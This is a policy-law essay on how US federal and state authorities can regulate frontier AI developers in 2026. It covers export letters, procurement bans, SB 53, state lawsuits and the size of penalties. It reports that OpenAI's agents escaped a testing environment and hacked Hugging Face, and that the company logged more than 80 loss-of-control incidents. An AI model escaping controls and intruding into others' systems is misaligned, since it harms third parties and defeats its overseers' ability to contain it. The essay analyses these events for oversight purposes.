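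Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued to overturn the directive, as reported in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week after the suit, which gave the government a strong argument that the case was moot. The main legal question from June may therefore stay open until Commerce sends another letter.

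### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies prioritize government contracts, direct how materials and facilities are used, and collect information about an industry. The Institute for Law & AI listed the Act first in its survey of existing powers over frontier AI, which is ordered roughly from most to least relevant.

President Biden relied on the Act in 2023, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Act to make the company supply its models without the safety restrictions in its contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

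Congress set most of the Defense Production Act to expire on 30 September 2025, and recent reports of its use don't show that its compulsory powers are still in force. Trump invoked the Act for weapons production in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, but he used a section on voluntary agreements, which the expiry clause exempts. In October the administration was steering money from the Act to energy projects (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)), but funding a project doesn't require the power to compel a company. Officials would have to point to a law extending the compulsory powers before using them on a developer in December 2026.

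Even when used fully, the Act works better for ordering production than for stopping it. The Institute for Law & AI considers whether the President could direct scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or order careless developers to do other work first. It says this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it unlikely. Presidents have rarely used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War, though Trump used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks and gloves during the pandemic. The penalties would not deter a large company either, since a willful violation carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

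The section on voluntary agreements may be more useful. Companies that act under an agreement approved by the President have a defense against antitrust claims. That defense could help the Accord's signatories, who promised to meet regularly about standards. But the section would not punish companies that stop cooperating.

### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The ruling did not change the power to block transactions, which underlies most American sanctions.

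The Treasury already uses this law to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the President could probably bar a developer from serving customers in a hostile country. He could not easily use it against a release to Americans or a poorly isolated test in California, because neither obviously involves a foreign interest.

Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the Act. In 2020, judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A model's written answers arguably qualify too. The government does not appear to have used the Act against an American frontier developer's models.

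### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic justified these safety commitments partly by saying it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026.

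When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The statute also covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Anthropic was not one. She noted that Hegseth had threatened, within a few days, to treat the company both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

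The appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fell within that language, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term rather than for its opinions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

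The second designation remains in force (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), and Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

The Pentagon thus punished a developer for keeping a safety commitment. Officials could also use their buying power to enforce commitments, by dropping a supplier that skipped promised tests. Either way, the developer would lose one customer but could still offer its product to others. Anthropic, for example, released Fable to the public three months after the Pentagon excluded the company.

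### Voluntary testing, with a threat behind it

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump ordered the voluntary system for examining frontier models. It allows developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use.

At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has ways to restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypasses the order, and that the industry now knows this. The system is therefore less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that declines to share a model breaks no law but risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

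OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that the government can get a company to restrict a product just by asking, as the FDA did when it asked Sarepta to stop shipping its gene therapy. But unlike Sarepta, an AI developer that receives a request from Commerce doesn't know what the agency would have to show to force compliance or how to contest it.

### Do these powers amount to a licensing system?

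The Institute for Law & AI wrote its survey before the events of 2026, while Biden's order was still in force. It asked whether the government could use existing powers to track and license AI chips and the creation and distribution of frontier models, and its short answer was "no". The export controls of June 2026 reached further into distribution than most lawyers would have expected, but they don't change that answer.

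| Power | Can it stop training in the US? | Can it stop a release to Americans? | Can it obtain safety test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No, but they can keep foreign staff away from a model | Not directly; in June it happened because Anthropic could not sort its users | As part of a license application |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by redirecting chips, if the compulsory powers are in force | No clear power | Yes, if the information power is in force |
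| Emergency economic powers | Not without a foreign interest | Not without a foreign interest | Only records of foreign transactions |
| Procurement exclusion | No | No, only government use and contractors' government work | If a contract requires them |
| June 2026 testing order | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |

The licensing claim is weakest for domestic release. If developers start checking users' nationality, the next letter may leave Americans with full access to a model that officials consider dangerous. A developer that expects such a letter has a commercial reason to build those checks now.

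A licensing system also tells companies what they have to do. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce had a plausible legal framework and objects mainly to the process. He calls the directive a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts, and he wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism.

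Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for information that a license applicant could normally look up. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same abilities, what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the restriction, and who would decide. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

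If Fable really could have given foreign intelligence services working cyberweapons, every day spent waiting for a hearing mattered. That urgency is the best defense of the letter, but it only justifies acting before a hearing, not denying one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor immediately and still give the owner a hearing afterwards.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes written notice, a chance to respond and correct the problem, fixed timelines and an appeal. It warns that companies may share less about their vulnerabilities if disclosing them leads to a recall. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. For example, a regulator with a wider range of powers could have ordered Anthropic to close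 one gap in Fable's safeguards within a week while leaving the model running.

### What a court might say

A company has limited grounds for challenging an export letter in court. Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary or unauthorized decisions. Judge Lin used it against the Pentagon. But Congress exempted export control decisions from that law in the 2018 Act, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the first kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" that rarely succeeds.

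This exemption may weaken a potentially strong argument based on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it may help less against an export letter than against other agency actions. The meaning of "release" also comes from a regulation, and judges still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. They are less willing to defer when the reading is new and surprising, as Commerce's apparently was after its three opinions on cloud software.

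Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit climate rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), and three of the six justices in the tariff majority also relied on it. A single letter about two models may be too narrow to trigger it. If Commerce sent similar letters to every frontier developer and required its approval for each release, judges would have much more reason to ask where Congress had authorized a licensing system.

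There are two plausible free speech arguments. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer or customer could argue that it also protects a model's answers, though the government would reply that it is controlling what the software can do, not what it expresses. The other argument is retaliation. Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic, and a judge might treat this as evidence of hostility. But Lutnick did not work for Hegseth, and Anthropic would have to show that Lutnick's security reason was a pretext.

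A due process claim would depend on how urgently the government needed to act. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington held in *Hesai v. Department of Defense* that, unless there is a particular need for speed, the government must give a company notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. Anthropic could argue that it deserved at least the same protections before losing the right to supply its own product abroad. Commerce would answer that it had to act quickly because a dangerous model was already in public use.

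### Stopping a release without enforcing a promise

None of these legal arguments depends on whether the developer kept its promises. If a company promises to have outside experts test its next model and then skips the test, Commerce cannot send a letter on that ground. It has to find a national-security risk from foreign access, and it could find the same risk if the experts had tested the model. Commerce restricted Fable even though Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before release.

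Commerce could use export law to enforce particular promises by writing them into a license. Export licenses often include conditions, and breaking a condition is an export violation subject to the penalties described above. Commerce could have let Anthropic keep serving foreign customers on condition that it hired an outside auditor or reported new flaws within a day. Instead, Commerce dropped the license requirement in exchange for looser commitments, so breaking those is probably not an export violation. Even a well-written license would give officials control only over exports.

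Officials also depend heavily on others to tell them about problems. Another company reportedly found the weakness in Fable. Commerce has its own evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but no law lets them enter a developer's offices or demand an unreleased model.

Unlike fraud and consumer law, export controls allow officials to act before harm occurs. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the models. But it could not have used the same power to prevent the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a test on its own systems, and neither running a test nor breaking into an American company's servers counts as exporting a model. At most, Commerce could have used a letter to keep OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the model.

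A shutdown is also a severe sanction, since the company loses a product's revenue from the first day. Officials showed in June that they are willing to impose one, but it is doubtful whether they would do so evenhandedly. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. No similar letter to OpenAI appears to have become public after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though such letters are confidential. These events give developers good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration, but much less reason to think that keeping their safety commitments would protect them.

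## State safety laws and the federal effort to displace them

California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer simply for failing to follow its own safety framework, a power no federal official has. That power comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Trump administration wants to replace them all with one national standard.

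### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause applies only to these large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

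SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. A promise to protect teenagers from a chatbot's bad advice would normally fall outside the law.

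A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any release. If OpenAI's framework described precautions that staff skipped in July, the attorney general could claim a breach without showing that anyone had bought the model.

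When it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. About every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from using its models internally.

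SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, a defense that federal consumer law does not offer. The exemption does not cover the duty to comply with the framework, so a developer that forgot to run a promised assessment has still broken the law.

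Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

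The July intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53. California's best argument would be that the agents deceived OpenAI. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exception for evaluations designed to provoke the behavior probably would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents did deceive OpenAI, rather than just find a hole in OpenAI's network, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

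The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. Such an employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of SB 53 or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees in other roles, such as an engineer who overhears something, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

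Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law includes no power to halt a model. The attorney general might get an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and lets a judge order a company to stop.

### What the other state laws add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an AI oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which could catch a skipped test even if the company conceals it in its published documents. California mostly depends on the company, a whistleblower or a subpoena to reveal skipped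 tests.

California's 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check AI systems. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to recognize private organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a plan to enroll AI auditors with the state and set standards for their conduct. The Accord has no such rules for its external auditors, whom each company chooses.

### The Midas Project's allegation

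The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. The allegations show how the law's duty to follow a framework works in practice.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assess every new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each category, OpenAI is to assign the model one of three risk tiers, each with its own precautions. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models gave no risk tier in any category.

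OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

That answer is fairly persuasive for hacking, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so customers and officials had a warning. The answer is weaker for loss of control, which is what happened in July, because the Midas Project says the framework does not assess that risk.

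The attorney general would have to show that, more likely than not, OpenAI is a large frontier developer, its framework commits it to assigning tiers, and it did not assign them. OpenAI's revenue makes the first point easy to prove. The second depends on the framework's exact wording and on whether a court accepts that work under one document can satisfy a promise in another. He would not have to prove intent, harm or that any customer was misled.

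The third depends on OpenAI's internal records, since it may have assigned tiers without publishing them. If it assigned none, it probably broke its framework. If it assigned them but left the results out of its transparency reports, it may have broken the separate duty to summarize its assessments. OpenAI's best defense is that its Preparedness Framework summaries gave the same information in different words.

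The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not settle. Counting each release would give three violations and a maximum of $3 million, while counting each missing tier would give 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million.

California does not appear to have brought a penalty case over the missing tiers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had made an earlier SB 53 allegation in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI rejected that one too. California sued OpenAI in November, but news accounts of the complaint described claims under older, more general laws.

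### Why a modest promise is safer

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them," the AI developers, "to choose what the rules are." Suppose one developer promises four assessments for each model and completes three, while another promises to "consider loss-of-control risks where appropriate" and completes none. The first has plainly broken its framework, but the second has a respectable defense even though its models have had less testing.

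SB 53 sets a low minimum standard. A company has to address all ten subjects, but it can describe a weak approach to each. It can also change its framework, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not make clear which version binds the company in the meantime. If Anthropic's old pause pledge had been part of its SB 53 framework, the company could still have dropped it as long as it explained why.

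Legislators chose this design because a statute that named particular tests could be out of date within a year. Publication also lets customers and journalists compare companies, so an embarrassingly thin framework hurts a company in other ways. But after the Midas case, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to leave the tiers out of its next framework. Annual audits would not fix this if auditors only checked a company's conduct against its own undemanding framework.

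A state can get firmer promises when a company needs something from it. OpenAI needed the consent of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025. In return, it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Federal foreign-investment negotiators have similar leverage. But California's leverage applies only to OpenAI, and only because the company began as a charity.

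### California's suit over the July intrusion

Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena, and sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. It was the first suit by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

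The Unfair Competition Law claim partly concerns broken promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

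State consumer law has two advantages over the Federal Trade Commission Act here. California can seek civil penalties for a first violation and ask the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so eighty violations by the two named OpenAI entities would cost at most $400,000. But courts can count each deceptive message, rather than each incident, as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

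The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so it could apply to a developer that had made none. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of the community, such as a blocked highway or a polluted river. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California court made companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

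Other courts have resisted extending nuisance law this far. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought regulating products was a job for legislators. OpenAI could make a similar argument, and SB 53 might strengthen that argument because California's legislature has already decided how to regulate catastrophic risk. The state could reply that SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place.

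OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It points to the reports it published and the safeguards it strengthened. The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. In the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The litigation should let California demand internal records that outside researchers never saw. As of the November press accounts, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

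### Florida and the eight-state suits

Most of the other state cases are about ChatGPT's responses to users. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company marketed the chatbot as safe although it encouraged delusions, self-harm and violence. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

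These suits still bear on frontier safety. The complaints cite the cybersecurity incidents among the states' concerns, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to a Reuters story in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). No federal agency can issue that kind of stop order. Of the states' requests, I least expect a judge to grant this one, because an injunction should match the violation proved, and a chatbot that flatters teenagers is very different from a self-improving model.

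Florida acted earlier and has gone further. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Naming Altman matters because a civil court can hold an executive personally liable for deception he took part in, without proof of the criminal intent that a prosecutor would have to show.

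Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that Uthmeier later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. No ruling on that request appears to be public. His criminal investigation of ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting has not led to announced charges, and OpenAI denies responsibility. He is also promoting a bill to impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. His support for the bill suggests that he sees gaps in current criminal law.

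Lyn reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June about subjects including its deep learning models and their tendency to flatter users. Each of these officials can sue without federal approval, which makes state enforcement harder to end than a federal task force.

### Can state criminal law fill the gap?

State hacking laws can be somewhat broader than the federal one. California's Penal Code punishes a person who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission and takes its data, while the main federal offenses require intentional access. The code also covers someone who knowingly helps to provide a means of unauthorized access. This would make it easier to convict an engineer who saw an intrusion and let it continue, but not one who never suspected it.

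New York's crime of criminal facilitation can apply to someone who gives another person the means to commit a felony while believing that person probably intends a crime. Federal law on aiding a crime, by contrast, generally requires the helper to want the crime to succeed. Facilitation could therefore matter if a developer kept serving a customer it believed was probably planning a cyberattack. It fits an escaped AI agent poorly, because the statute requires the developer to have helped a "person" who intended a crime.

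In civil cases, California's AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Common Dreams, they can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else shares the blame.

This could shape the argument in San Francisco. OpenAI has described the July attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Under AB 316, the lack of human direction would not be a defense by itself, so OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". AB 316 does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

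### The federal campaign

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can expressly displace, or preempt, state law, as it did when it stopped states from regulating airline prices and routes. Courts can also find preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, but a president's policy preference is not enough to preempt state law.

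President Trump has tried to displace state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order against "excessive" state AI rules, and in January the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The department's Super Intelligence Task Force took over its cases and staff in October. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that creating a task force does not displace any state law. The department has to win in court against each law it wants to displace.

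According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Bondi's memo lists interstate commerce and existing federal regulations among the grounds for suing. Both grounds look weak against SB 53. Congress has passed no safety statute for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

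A free speech challenge is a more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court for the western states held that California probably could not make social media companies publish reports on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework likewise forces it to publish its views on a contested subject. California would answer that SB 53 requires facts about managing a physical danger, which are closer to a safety data sheet than to a political opinion. The duty to report incidents confidentially to an emergency office would be easier to defend, and could survive even if courts struck down the publication duties.

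Elon Musk's xAI has already made similar arguments against another California law, which requires developers to summarize their training data. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that other transparency laws could face the same claims. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries instead of suing.

In its best-known case, the Justice Department in April 2026 joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law that required developers of high-risk systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The department claimed that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended discrimination while permitting some discrimination to promote diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported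 that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July. The administration got the result it wanted but no precedent it could use elsewhere, and the equal protection argument has no obvious application to SB 53.

In Minnesota, by contrast, a federal judge refused in September to block the state's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. The department supported xAI's challenge to the ban, but the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests heavily favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling is only modest encouragement for California, since most judges would readily accept that sexualized fakes cause harm.

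Congress could settle the matter, but it has struggled to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 legislators circulated a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also contained preemption measures. The same week OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would displace "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Senator Ed Markey has instead introduced a bill to block federal funding for Trump's order. In mid-November legislators were still debating what to do.

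Companies have a fair complaint about inconsistent state rules. A developer that discovers one incident may face a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California, with different definitions of what it has to report. California partly anticipated this by letting its emergency office designate a federal reporting standard that is equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts to follow that standard is treated as complying with the state's incident rules. The standard can even be a guidance document. A developer that opts in and then ignores it breaks California law, so a state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable.

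### What would survive preemption

SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. How much else would go with it depends on what Congress wrote.

| State power | If Congress displaced only frontier safety laws | If Congress displaced all state law on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Gone | Gone |
| AB 316 | Probably survives | Probably gone |
| Consumer protection and nuisance suits | Probably survive | Depends on the exceptions |
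| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| State hacking and manslaughter laws | Survive | Probably survive |

Under the narrower version, Bonta could probably continue his November suit, and a district attorney could still bring charges over a death. Federal consumer, securities and fraud law would apply as before. But no state could penalize a developer merely for skipping a test that the developer's own framework required, and developers would no longer have a statutory duty to report incidents to California.

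Preemption would also remove the duty to publish a framework. A company could then take its framework down or rewrite it as a statement of values, leaving regulators with fewer specific promises to compare with its conduct. A federal law could prevent this by including its own publication duty, so a state attorney general deciding whether to oppose preemption would want to know what Congress was offering in exchange.

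## Whether the threat of punishment changes what companies do

A penalty for ignoring a safety framework protects the public mainly if it leads developers to follow the framework in the first place. In a simple economic model, a company that weighs costs against benefits will avoid a violation if the probability of punishment, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain.

The same reasoning suggests how large a fine should be. In an example from FindLaw, an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four. The best fine is $4,000, because offenders then pay $1,000 on average, equal to the harm. A government can therefore catch fewer offenders and still deter the rest by fining more heavily, though Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, point out that this imposes extra risk on people who dislike risk. If a statute caps the fine, officials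 cannot raise it to make up for a low chance of detection.

### A $1 million penalty and a 3% fine

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue, although the revenue figures are uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes.

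OpenAI later told investors that its revenue in September was running at almost $50 billion a year, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). The earlier, higher figure came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. The annual rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

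The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. OpenAI's maximum would currently be lower, because the law uses the previous financial year's turnover and the company has grown quickly.

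Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised to spend three weeks testing a new model that will raise its revenue by 10%. If it skips the test, the extra revenue starts three weeks sooner, which brings in about $290 million.

| Maximum penalty | Expected cost if the chance of punishment is 10% | Expected cost if the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $250,000 |
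| $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) | $150 million | $375 million |

The $1 million penalty would not deter this company even if punishment were certain. The 3% fine would deter it only if the chance of paying in full were at least about one in five. A somewhat lower chance might be enough, because running a model costs money and the true gain is therefore smaller than $290 million.

These figures leave out the value of beating a competitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If an early release raised that valuation by 1%, investors would gain $12.5 billion, more than eight times the 3% fine. They would lose the same amount if a scandal lowered it by 1%.

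So reputation could matter far more than fines, but the evidence suggests that this depends on who gets hurt, because customers and investors seem to care less when a company harms strangers than when it cheats them. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost about seven and a half times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. For environmental violations, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that companies' market value fell by little more than the legal penalty.

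An escaped agent mostly harms third parties. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack, though it might have risen faster without it.

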